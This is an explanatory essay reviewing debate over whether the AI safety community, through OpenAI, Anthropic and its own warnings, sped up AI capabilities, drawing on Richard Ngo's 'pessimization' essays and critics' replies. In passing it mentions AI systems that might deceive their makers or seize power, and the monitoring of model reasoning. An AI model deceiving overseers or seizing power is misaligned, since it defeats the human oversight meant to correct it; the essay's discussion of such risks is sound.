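*What just happened?* quotes a passage from *Empire of AI* in which Karen Hao calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable". She argues that the race could only have begun at OpenAI, because no other laboratory had the same mix of billionaire founders, unusual ideology and Altman's gift for raising money. Ngo replies that she isn't taking Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the long-standing tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper.

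To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose it costs $10 million to train a model like GPT-3 in 2020, and the price of computing halves every two years. The same model costs $1.25 million in 2026 and a little over $300,000 in 2030, when a university department could afford to train one out of curiosity. A surprising result would then attract money, even if OpenAI had never existed.

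If Hao means that nobody else would ever have built large language models, Ngo is right. But ten years is a very long time in a dispute where people argue over weeks. Cheaper chips also can't explain the scale of what followed. Ngo himself cites a finding that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Hao was writing about that scale as well as the idea, and she has a better case on scale.

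Google's research is stronger evidence that the race was coming. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2021 they had a chatbot called LaMDA, which they later trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. Two of LaMDA's researchers left to start Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. None of this work relied on the AI safety community in any obvious way. Yet Google had kept LaMDA from the public, so a rich company could have the technology without starting a race.

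Other rich companies caught up quickly once the race had begun. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* cites scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In July 2024, a Meta model that anyone could download scored one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. Any pact among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to slow down would therefore have had to include Meta and xAI. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI laboratory, was still unpersuaded by the community's arguments in 2024.

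These scores show how fast a rich company can follow, but they don't show that it would have gone first. Meta and xAI were copying a product that had already made its owner famous. Musk had also helped found OpenAI before he founded xAI, so he is a poor example of a competitor with no ties to the community.

The commenter on Ngo's opening essay who thought that publicity for AGI was bound to recruit some racers also thought that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment. If so, perhaps no available plan would have produced a better ratio of alignment to capabilities. This may be true, but anyone who defends the community this way concedes that the warnings recruited the racers. Their defence is that nobody could have warned people more safely, and the only alternative was to keep quiet.

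### Why it might not have

Before about 2018 hardly anyone with the means to build AGI was seriously trying to. Even DeepMind, which existed for that purpose, struggled to find staff for the two teams that took it most seriously. Ngo remembers that the AGI team consisted mostly of engineers, because so few research scientists wanted to work on AGI. In 2019 Jan Leike gave DeepMind's safety team a talk arguing that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks that almost nobody else at the company except Legg had much sympathy for this view. (Leike was too optimistic about the date, but much closer than most of his colleagues.)

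A LessWrong commenter argued in the community's defence that each person who believes in something matters more when few others do. The commenter thought safety people did a fairly small part of all capabilities work but a much larger part of the work by people who took AGI seriously. The commenter expected one more recruit to make far less difference now that everyone in the industry talks about AGI. Ngo doubted this because he thinks most researchers who talk about AGI today do so because it has become respectable, and that the few who work out for themselves what comes next are still responsible for much of the acceleration.

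Ngo also has a good answer to the argument that somebody else would have released a chatbot. In 2022 the main candidates were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and at all three, researchers who said they were working on alignment had helped to build the chatbot. Each group could truthfully say that holding back would achieve little because the other two were so close, but the other two groups could use the same excuse. Ngo calls the result a "colossal coordination failure". Functional decision theory raises the same problem about Anthropic's early investors.

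Character.AI and LaMDA make Ngo's answer weaker than it looks. If all three laboratories had agreed to wait, someone outside the community would probably have had a popular chatbot within a year or two. But that delay would still have been much longer than any of the three could have achieved alone, and it is the relevant one for judging what the community as a whole did.

Ngo calls the habit of mind behind such failures "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone decides that an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and ends up pushing the world towards it faster. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* replies that people may have judged their power correctly. Suppose safety-minded staff can win a political fight inside a laboratory only if they make up half the workforce, and they make up 5%. Telling them to be braver won't help, and they would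 do better to recruit. It also points out that safety-minded staff often lost such fights at OpenAI, despite a board that at one point fired the chief executive.

That is a fair account of why the community couldn't stop the race, but speeding something up takes far less power than stopping it. Amodei needed the support of a few other leaders to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, whereas stopping everyone else from doing so would have required governments to act. People who felt powerless because they couldn't stop AI could easily have underestimated how much they were speeding it up.

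### Discounting the harm but not the good

Defenders often say that the harm would have happened anyway, then take full credit for the good. A commenter on Ngo's essay called this "a kind of accounting fraud". A hypothetical example shows how much this can change the overall assessment.

Whether an act does more harm than good can depend on what others would have done without it. Suppose an act does 10 units of harm and 6 of good. If no one else would have done any of either, it leaves the world 4 units worse off. If others would have done 90% of the harm but none of the good, the act adds only 1 unit of harm and all 6 units of good, so its net effect is plus 5. If others would have done 90% of both, it adds 1 unit of harm and 0.6 of good, so its net effect is minus 0.4.

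Another commenter thought the accusation of fraud was ungenerous, because counterfactual accounting "cuts both ways". This person argued that even a lab that didn't want to win would have to keep up with the leaders to have any effect on safety. That is a reason to accept some harm, but it doesn't show how much of the good would have happened anyway, which was the complaint.

It can be fair to treat harm and good differently. In the example, if others would have done 90% of the harm, the act is worthwhile as long as they would have done less than about 83% of the good. Many companies want more capable AI for the money, but few would pay for research whose only use is to stop a future system from seizing power, so a worried researcher who does that research may be hard to replace.

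The defence that others would have done the work anyway is much stronger for some research than for the rest. Christiano says companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. If he is right, they would also have got the better-behaved models that came with it, so he has to discount the benefit of his work along with the harm. Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks helped sell few products in its early years, so it is easier to believe that companies would have done less of it without people like him. Defenders rarely estimate how much of the benefit and harm would have happened anyway, and without those estimates nobody can tell whether the net effect was good or bad.

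### What Marks thinks Ngo leaves out

Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who would have made the same choices as Christiano, thought everything depended on whether they had really made things worse. He complained that Ngo had listed the harms at length but seemed to assume there were almost no benefits.

Marks suggested several ways things could be worse. Today's models could do a great deal of damage, he wrote, but mostly don't. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They also help somewhat with work that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating why another model misbehaved. He could imagine an equally capable system that was superb at increasing the money in a bank account but useless for helping people understand their situation.

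He credited much of this to companies building AI from language models. Many researchers think that a model trained on human writing picks up a broadly human character, and that this is the main reason current systems behave as well as they do. If safety researchers helped the industry choose language models over agents that learn everything by trial and error, they may have done a lot of good while also speeding up AI.

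Marks also thought some acceleration was unavoidable. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment, so almost any progress on alignment will help companies sell them. He therefore considered it "far from decisive" to show that alignment research sped up capabilities. He added that companies still compete mainly on intelligence, and that a very clever model is valuable even if it isn't especially well aligned.

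One person objected that Marks was imagining a world in which nobody aligned the models but companies released them just as quickly. A company that can't make its model behave risks lawsuits, arrests and regulation, so it would have to hold the model back, and would then have less money to train the next one. This is a serious problem for Marks's comparison, because the badly behaved models in his alternative world would have arrived later and had fewer users.

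A related objection was that companies fix obvious problems without any help. If safety researchers fix such a problem early, the company moves on sooner, and everyone loses years they could have spent on less obvious problems. Another commenter replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not alarming enough to make the world stop and wait, so a company left to itself might patch it badly and carry on. Each argument seems right about a different kind of work. Companies were always going to work on making chatbots polite, but they might not have worked on checking whether chatbots deceive their makers.

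Some of the benefits come from the community's warnings and have little to do with its research. One commenter asked Ngo to imagine that everyone worried about extinction had left the field 15 years ago. The commenter argued that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on, more slowly. When the danger became urgent, no head of an AI company would have admitted it in public, and anyone who raised it with a senator would have looked like a complete outsider. On LessWrong, *evalu's Shortform* similarly argues that people would have started worrying about AI eventually, and that Yudkowsky and others who were involved early made sure the subject came with habits of careful reasoning. Without them, it might have become a movement of clever, panicky people who avoided arguing with their allies.

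Ngo might say that this is roughly the movement he has been describing. More importantly, these are reasons to be glad that the community existed and spoke up, which it could have done without building GPT-3. The commenter who imagined everyone leaving partly answered this by arguing that the people who build AI should be afraid of it, and that they won't be if everyone who is afraid resigns.

### Bubbles and arms factories

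Ngo accepted that many things had gone much better than people expected, but he thought the community had mostly been lucky and warned against inferring that its strategy was good. Marks agreed that it was important to distinguish luck from good strategy. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because some researchers at DeepMind argued at the time that language models would be safer. It is unclear whether their arguments had any influence on the choice of language models, which also worked better.

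Ngo then compared the AI race to the years before the First World War. Each country's leaders had reasons that sounded fairly sensible. Germany needed to arm because Britain had so many colonies, and Britain needed to act while it still could because Germany was rising. In hindsight, they were all swept away by fear and ambition. Ngo said that at the turning points of the AI race, he usually finds someone who can explain very fluently why their work is calming things down.

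Marks thought this was a good criticism of people who want their preferred company to win. He wasn't sure it applied to a medic who takes part in a war only to reduce suffering, or to an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help the army fight. His test of his own motives was whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his research. If so, he probably isn't doing it to help Anthropic win. He admitted that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable and some colleagues worry about helping competitors.

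Ngo liked the comparison with the engineer and extended it. He described a group in 1905 that sees the war coming and warns everyone how terrible modern weapons will be. The warnings lead several governments to set up weapons laboratories, and some of the group's leaders go to work there on aiming systems. The systems work so well that hundreds of billions of dollars go into arms. Soon, people who want to prevent the war usually go to work on aiming systems. Ngo added that weapons engineers would also have trouble publishing their results.

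The story is effective partly because Ngo chose its outcome. He doesn't say how many civilians the better aim saved, which is the kind of figure Marks had asked for. But he does include the fact that safer weapons attract more investment, a drawback that is easy to miss when someone considers only their own project. ChatGPT likewise attracted more investment to AI.

Ngo's essay had already used the example of a financial adviser who says the stock market is in a bubble, but offers to invest your money while prices are rising and sell just before they fall. Such an offer deserves great scepticism, because the right moment to sell depends on what other investors do, and they are all trying to guess that moment too. Meanwhile, your money makes the bubble bigger. A laboratory that plans to race now and stop at the dangerous moment is making a similar promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment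 to pause unilaterally, which suggests how hard such a promise is to keep.

The comparison applies less to work that would be useful whenever the race ended, such as finding a reliable way to detect deception. Ngo's advice to prefer "more robust strategies" seems to allow for such work, and he and Marks might agree about it even though they disagree about most of what Anthropic does.

### Compared with what?

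Ngo criticises the people who sped up AI, but he does not claim that doing so was bad overall. He writes in *What just happened?* that judging this would take a kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. One commenter objected that the people Ngo criticises had always accepted that faster AI was bad if nothing else changed, but believed that other effects of their work outweighed the harm. To show they were wrong, the commenter argued, Ngo would have to say how bad the acceleration was. Ngo admitted that he couldn't show the harm was larger, and said the defences relied on counterfactuals that were too hard to evaluate.

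This is consistent of him, but it means his essay doesn't show that the community made the world worse. He does make a good case that the community sped up capabilities while saying it would do the opposite.

Even the claim that the community failed by its own standard depends on which alternative one compares with the real world. That standard was differential progress, meaning how advanced alignment is at a given level of capabilities. One commenter thought alignment would be further behind if the whole community had never existed. Another considered a world in which the same people had refused to do any capabilities work. Most of Anthropic's staff might then be doing alignment research, whereas this commenter guessed that 90% of them now work on capabilities.

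The first commenter objected that the second comparison could condemn almost anyone. Effective altruists could have done more for farm animals if none of them had gone to work on AI, but nobody would say that the movement had therefore harmed animals. This is a reasonable defence of people who chose another cause, but a less convincing one of people who chose capabilities work and said it was for alignment. The community has probably done some good by the first comparison, even though it has probably wasted a large part of its talent by the second.

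### Estimating the community's share

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the progress in AI the community is responsible for. The guesses range from six months to 40 years, and none comes with a calculation. One LessWrong commenter guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind. Another had supposed that most people's estimates of the acceleration were between 10 and 40 years. A commenter on Ngo's essay, who thought other companies had been scaling up neural networks since 2012, put it at two to four years at most.

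By headcount, the safety community was a very small part of the field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when OpenAI had around 400 staff, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide and guesses that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning. Safety researchers were therefore about 0.3% of the total. But a headcount gives Amodei the same weight as a student with one conference paper, and it leaves out members of the community who had gone to work on capabilities. Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, which is hard to reconcile with counting everyone equally.

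*Safetywashing* checked more systematically whether models' scores on safety tests rose with their general ability. This was strongly true of about half the tests examined, including tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, according to the researchers' comment under Ngo's essay. They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety test publish this correlation instead of just arguing that the test is about safety. Someone asked whether they had results for models from 2025 and 2026, which would be useful.

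Their method can show that a line of safety research overlaps with capabilities, but not who caused the progress. A safety score may rise simply because somebody else built a better model. To estimate the community's share, a researcher would have to list the main advances, judge how much each one improved AI, decide who counts as a member, and estimate how long an outsider would have taken to do the same. The researcher would also have to imagine all the members gone at once, because removing only OpenAI or only Anthropic would make that lab's contribution look small while the other was still there.

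Ngo thinks that helping to create the AGI companies should count as capabilities work, just as research does, and that estimates of the safety community's contribution will be far too low if they leave it out. An estimate would also have to subtract the ideas that members of the community kept to themselves. A member of Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models space to think and better tools for acting as agents. The group saw these as easy ways to make AI more capable, so it wrote nothing about them. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money.

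Ideas like these are probably the best available evidence on how replaceable the community was, because they show how long outsiders took to catch up. Ngo gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its steps before it answers. A researcher known as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became widespread and, as Ngo understands it, kept fairly quiet for fear of speeding up AI. Another researcher pressed EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, not to publicise the technique, but is no longer sure this made any difference. Still, the rest of the field took over a year to catch up with a trick that anyone could have tried by typing a different question, and a discovery that required a supercomputer could have taken longer.

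One example is far too few, and more would be hard to collect, since anyone can claim to have had a brilliant idea and suppressed it. A reader of Ngo's essay suggested publishing such ideas as hashes, scrambled strings that reveal nothing but let people prove later what they had written. Another reader had considered this but decided against it, because to prove that an idea was any good he would have had to write it up properly and perhaps run experiments, which is a lot of work for something he hoped nobody would use.

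## How insiders explain the record and what they ask of those responsible

People who dreaded an AI race took part in one, which is odd even if they sped AI up by only a few months. Insiders disagree about why. Richard Ngo blames fear and self-deception. Wei Dai, who declined to invest in Anthropic, thinks people are bad at strategy. Others think the community did about as well as anyone could have in its place. The remedy depends on who is right, because the community needs to change more if it fooled itself than if it was unlucky.

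### Ngo's theory of pessimization

Ngo uses "pessimization", the opposite of optimization, to mean that a group's efforts push the world away from its own stated goal, though not necessarily to the worst possible result. Sometimes outsiders do the damage with something the group gave them. In his example, a group builds a system for deflecting asteroids, but dangerous asteroids hit Earth so rarely that the most likely cause of an impact might be somebody misusing the system to steer one here. He thinks the early warnings about AGI went wrong in a similar way. Campaigners raised the alarm without giving people much to do about it, and some of those who listened founded AGI companies.

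Most of *What just happened?* is about other cases, in which a group's own members do the damage. Ngo starts with individuals, arguing that the future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find a scenario in which the work they want to do will help. Someone who would enjoy a well-paid job at a leading laboratory will tend to dwell on scenarios in which that job helps.

Colleagues might have caught this kind of reasoning, but Ngo thinks they were too afraid of criticising powerful people in public and too used to treating every disagreement as an honest mistake. As a result, the community never openly established who was fooling themselves and who was lying, and it gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years.

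Outsiders may trust a company because an employee whose judgement they respect hasn't criticised it, without realising that the employee wouldn't have criticised it anyway. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there, although he believes Christiano opposed part of its strategy internally. Others took Christiano's thoughtfulness as a point in the company's favour. Most people don't criticise their employers, and Ngo doesn't think Christiano was unusual in this.

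### Ngo's own conduct

Ngo admits that he did no better. Money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He told Manifold that Altman, who wanted a futurist at the company, had contacted him on Facebook, and that the two then met fairly regularly. When Altman argued that faster progress would make AI safer, Ngo recalls flinching from the possibility that Altman didn't mean it.

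While writing his essay, Ngo reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few posts before ChatGPT that discussed criticising the AGI companies. Ngo found that he had given it a strong downvote, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He writes that he was "viscerally horrified" to see how sycophantic he had been.

Ngo describes a more recent mistake in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. Shortly before the series came out, he accepted a job at Resolution, an alignment research organisation whose leaders include Geoffrey Irving. Resolution then withdrew the offer, fearing that his political posts would deter other recruits. Ngo concluded that he had been wrong to accept without thinking harder about how joining might do harm. He already worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research would advance AI capabilities, and he had shared a document about this during the interviews, but he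 hadn't pressed anyone on it.

Ngo's admission is candid, though he made it only after losing the job. He also published his criticism of Irving soon after Irving had helped to turn him away. Sebastian Mallaby's book gives much the same account of Irving at DeepMind, so the criticism doesn't rest on Ngo's word alone.

### Wei Dai and MIRI's small team

Dai's reply became the most upvoted comment under Ngo's opening essay. He argued that Ngo had given too little weight to how bad people in general are at strategy and philosophy, and he used MIRI as an example. For years MIRI had planned for a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, to build a friendly AI that would improve itself. Critics often wish that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, but Dai wrote that the money would have funded this plan.

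Ngo asked how Dai knew that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai pointed to MIRI's stated plans from around 2013 and the lack of a clear retraction. He also remembered Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, telling him later that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI had mostly given up on an AI that would act on humanity's values as a whole, and wanted a more limited one that could carry out a single decisive task. This is thin evidence for such a serious claim, but it seems to have had some effect on Ngo, who cited Dai's comment in his next essay for his understanding that MIRI had been trying to build AGI itself.

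Ngo's stronger reply was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". MIRI meant to work out a theory of how intelligent agents reason before it built anything, and it never got far enough to build anything dangerous, whereas OpenAI's researchers built powerful systems before they had such a theory. This is a good reason to blame MIRI less, but it doesn't show that MIRI had better judgement. If the theory had worked, a handful of people would have set out to build the most powerful machine in history, with hardly anyone to check their decisions.

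Ngo also complained that Dai's scepticism was so general that it could count against almost any plan. Dai replied that it had served him well, leading him to criticise MIRI's plan when most of LessWrong supported it and to stay out of Anthropic when few others did.

### Ordinary failure

Another LessWrong writer had already answered an earlier version of Ngo's theory. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that campaigners often lose because they choose hard problems and powerful opponents. They also make mistakes, and opportunists use their cause for their own ends. In the case of AI, according to the post, many people missed the warning about danger, while some businessmen fooled funders by talking about safety to raise money.

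The essay uses environmentalists to show why such mistakes are hard to avoid. To stop an oil refinery, a group may need to recruit people who worry about carbon emissions, people who love the countryside and neighbours who hate noise, but some of them will later oppose a wind farm. The essay criticises Ngo for comparing real movements with an imaginary one that never faces such choices. It argues that without the AI safety community, the people thinking about AGI would have been optimists who noticed the danger far too late, so the community performed "well above replacement".

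Ngo accepted much of this. He agreed that people could use the word "pessimization" to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult, and said he had criticised other writers for measuring the world against perfection. The concept is so far more a name for a pattern than an explanation of it, and he is trying to describe the mechanisms more precisely. He said that failing to do so should count significantly against the concept.

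Capabilities may also have been easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, as one commenter on Ngo's opening essay thought. If so, a group that divided its effort equally between the two would still have sped up capabilities more, even if nobody deceived themselves. This could explain why alignment fell behind, but not why people described capabilities work as alignment.

### What would tell the explanations apart

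If self-interest distorted people's reasoning, their mistakes should mostly have favoured their own jobs, money and access, and people with less to gain should have judged better. If Dai is right, the mistakes should show no such pattern, and some should have harmed the people who made them. If capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, researchers who refused to work on capabilities should have struggled with alignment too.

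The overhang arguments look more like self-interest than chance, because they all favoured speeding something up. Ngo also knows of people who worked on visas for AI researchers or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. If these were all honest errors, some would presumably have favoured slowing something down. MIRI's plan fits Dai's explanation better, since its staff could have earned far more elsewhere, though the prospect of personally saving the world is a temptation too. MIRI also kept away from the big companies and still failed to solve alignment, as one would expect if alignment is the harder problem. But the comparison isn't fair, because MIRI had far less money than those companies.

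Private messages from the time would be the best evidence of motive. Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a stronger language model for safety reasons. If his messages to colleagues about GPT-3 gave the same reasons, he was probably sincere, whether or not he was right. If they were mostly about beating rivals, Ngo's explanation would look much stronger. Musk's lawsuit made such messages about OpenAI's founding public, but accounts of the decision to build GPT-3 still rely heavily on memory.

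Fear explains the silence better than it explains the original decisions. Irving wrote in 2021 that former OpenAI staff with a poor impression of the company felt unable to speak freely. Bad strategic judgement alone doesn't explain why they kept quiet about a problem they had noticed.

### How common the self-criticism is

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety specialists conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes. They named many, and there was no consensus.

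| Criticism | People who made it |
|---|---|
| The community relied too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| It was too insular | 8 |
| It communicated badly with the public | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad | 5 |
| Its members deferred too much to a few leaders | 4 |
| It was too close to the AGI companies | 3 |
| It was wrong to campaign for a pause | 3 |
| It neglected public opinion and policy | 3 |

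The numbers are minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone. The sample also wasn't representative, and nobody from MIRI was available. Five of the 17 expressed regret about the companies, which shows that this view was respectable among specialists, but the interviews can't show how many people in the field shared it.

Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said the community's record had "quite possibly" harmed the world. Jamie Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had made politicians pay attention to AI.

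Ngo's and Dai's explanations both had support in the interviews. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, accused researchers of persuading themselves that the work they found fun was the best way to save the world. Ryan Greenblatt expected most of what people did to be mistaken, because "this is just some random group of people". Ngo, interviewed while he was still at OpenAI, complained that the community was too eager for money, influence and secrecy, so he held part of his present view at least two years before Resolution turned him down.

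The interviews ended before OpenAI disbanded its long-term alignment team and before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so criticism of the companies has probably grown since. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic is further evidence of this. But signing a statement about a company is much easier than admitting to having helped it, and the signatories weren't asked to admit that.

### Retrospectives and reasons stated in advance

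Ngo wants individuals, not a tribunal, to ask for honest public accounts of what happened and to let the answers influence whom they work for, fund and associate with.

Few of the people Ngo has in mind have written a retrospective. He gives Christiano some credit for one on human feedback but finds it defensive. The closest Irving has come is a short explanation of why he left DeepMind for the British government. When Ngo published his essay in August 2026, he counted Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, the researcher Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, among the influential people who had not written one. Yudkowsky had asked readers in 2025 to correct his account of the past, but that account covered Open Philanthropy's mistakes rather than his own. Ngo promised to write more about his own mistakes in later essays.

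Other insiders have done part of what he asks. Habryka explained his doubts at length when he closed the Lightcone offices, and Tallinn has debated his investments with critics. Jacob Hilton has publicly disowned much of his old defence of OpenAI.

Ngo also wants people to say in advance which beliefs a big decision depends on, and to admit it publicly if those beliefs prove false or they change their minds. He prefers these statements to come from individuals, because a group statement makes it too easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. If Amodei had published his intention to keep Anthropic from advancing capabilities, employees and supporters could have objected when he abandoned it. Ngo pointed out that nobody at Anthropic had publicly resigned over the change. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly the following month, but the reason he gave was the wider danger of extinction.

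*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have paid for independent capability tests and agreed to stop training stronger models once any model passed a certain score. Outsiders can check a score much more easily than a promise to be careful. But the essay says the community probably couldn't have won such an agreement without a lot of outside pressure, and that holding leaders accountable might only reveal how little power the community had.

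Ngo hopes that a commitment to virtues such as courage and honesty will protect people better than calculating consequences. One commenter objected that people can bend virtues too. For example, they can define honesty as never lying or as volunteering every important fact, depending on which suits them. Another replied that a community notices when somebody abandons a rule it has followed for years. Predictions about AI change all the time for good reasons, so a self-serving change is much easier to hide.

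### The cost of holding back

Ngo's other remedy is for people to refuse some jobs, money and influence. He suggests choosing as if on behalf of many people, since others may copy the choice or reason in the same way. Someone who chose this way would be less likely to join a distrusted company in the hope of limiting the harm. He praises MIRI for keeping its research private in case the work advanced capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, however, told FAR AI's interviewer that MIRI had been too secretive. She thought secret research got too little criticism and was probably not very good.

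Jan Kulveit, a member of the Prague group that kept quiet about its ideas for improving language models, thinks Ngo underestimates how hard his advice is to follow. People get almost no credit for things they decide not to do. He wrote that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous, instead of struggling for staff and money.

Kulveit made a similar point about attention. One of Ngo's main examples of integrity is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it. People listened to Kokotajlo largely because he had worked there. Kulveit argued that an even more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. He added that Ngo owes some of his own audience to his years at DeepMind and OpenAI.

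One reader replied that he could probably earn ten times his income in capabilities work, but that he wanted to stay alive a lot more than he wanted a few million dollars. Kulveit knew perhaps a few dozen people who could reason like this without harming themselves. He thought the incentives would change what most people believed. Without ever deciding to endanger everyone for money, they would gradually become convinced that the well-paid work was harmless or even helpful, and being intelligent would only help them find better arguments for it.

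Kulveit accepts much of Ngo's diagnosis but doubts that self-sacrifice can solve the problem. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make restraint easier for everyone else. Kulveit would rather change the incentives. Funders could help by supporting groups that hold back, but they would need a way to tell restraint from a lack of good ideas.

### Whether to assign blame

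In 2024 Stephen Fowler wanted to bar everyone who had recommended the OpenAI grant from decisions about AI safety. One reader instead proposed a blameless postmortem, a method that began in medicine and aviation and is now used by Google's engineers. Investigators assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, then look for the causes of the failure. People hide their mistakes if they expect punishment, and nobody can find out what Karnofsky did on OpenAI's board without his help.

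Another reader answered that this method suits a company whose boss can order an investigation and then make changes. Karnofsky and Christiano had no such boss, and much of the field depended on Open Philanthropy's money. The first reader conceded this made a difference, and said a demand for an investigation or an apology would have been more reasonable than Fowler's. The same reader asked whether MIRI should face similar scrutiny, since it had also done a lot to interest people in AGI.

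Others feared that punishing leaders for failed gambles would make them too cautious, since bad grants are easy to see but hardly anyone notices the good ones that funders were too timid to make.

The most useful suggestion was to judge leaders by how they had treated their critics. A leader who was wrong can deserve another chance if they admitted the decision was difficult and took objections seriously, but not if they used their influence to drown out the objections. Open Philanthropy does moderately well by this standard. It published its reasons for the grant and disclosed its conflicts of interest, and Dustin Moskovitz later discussed the grant with critics in public, but the published reasons never addressed the danger of a race.

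### The same history from outside

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic outside the community, describes the Singularity Summit, Tallinn's investments and the founding of Anthropic. Torres concludes that nobody has done more to speed up AGI than the people who fear it, and thinks there would probably be no AGI race yet without them. That last claim goes further than the evidence supports, because Google had developed much of the technology without the community's help.

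Torres wants governments to stop listening to rationalists and effective altruists, and objects to Tallinn's seat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Torres compares these groups to a man who drills a hole in a boat and then says everyone will drown unless he becomes captain.

Ngo is nearly as severe, writing that the alignment community has "lost any moral right" to seek power on altruistic grounds. But he thinks the danger is real and that most progress on alignment comes from people close to the community. He also considers alignment researchers more earnest than other elites, which gives him hope that some of them can learn from their mistakes. He thinks the community as a whole is doing very badly at this, though. Torres sees the movements themselves as the greatest danger. The history gives governments a good reason not to put these people in charge of AI, but a much weaker one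 to ignore their warnings, since someone who helped cause a danger can still be right about it.
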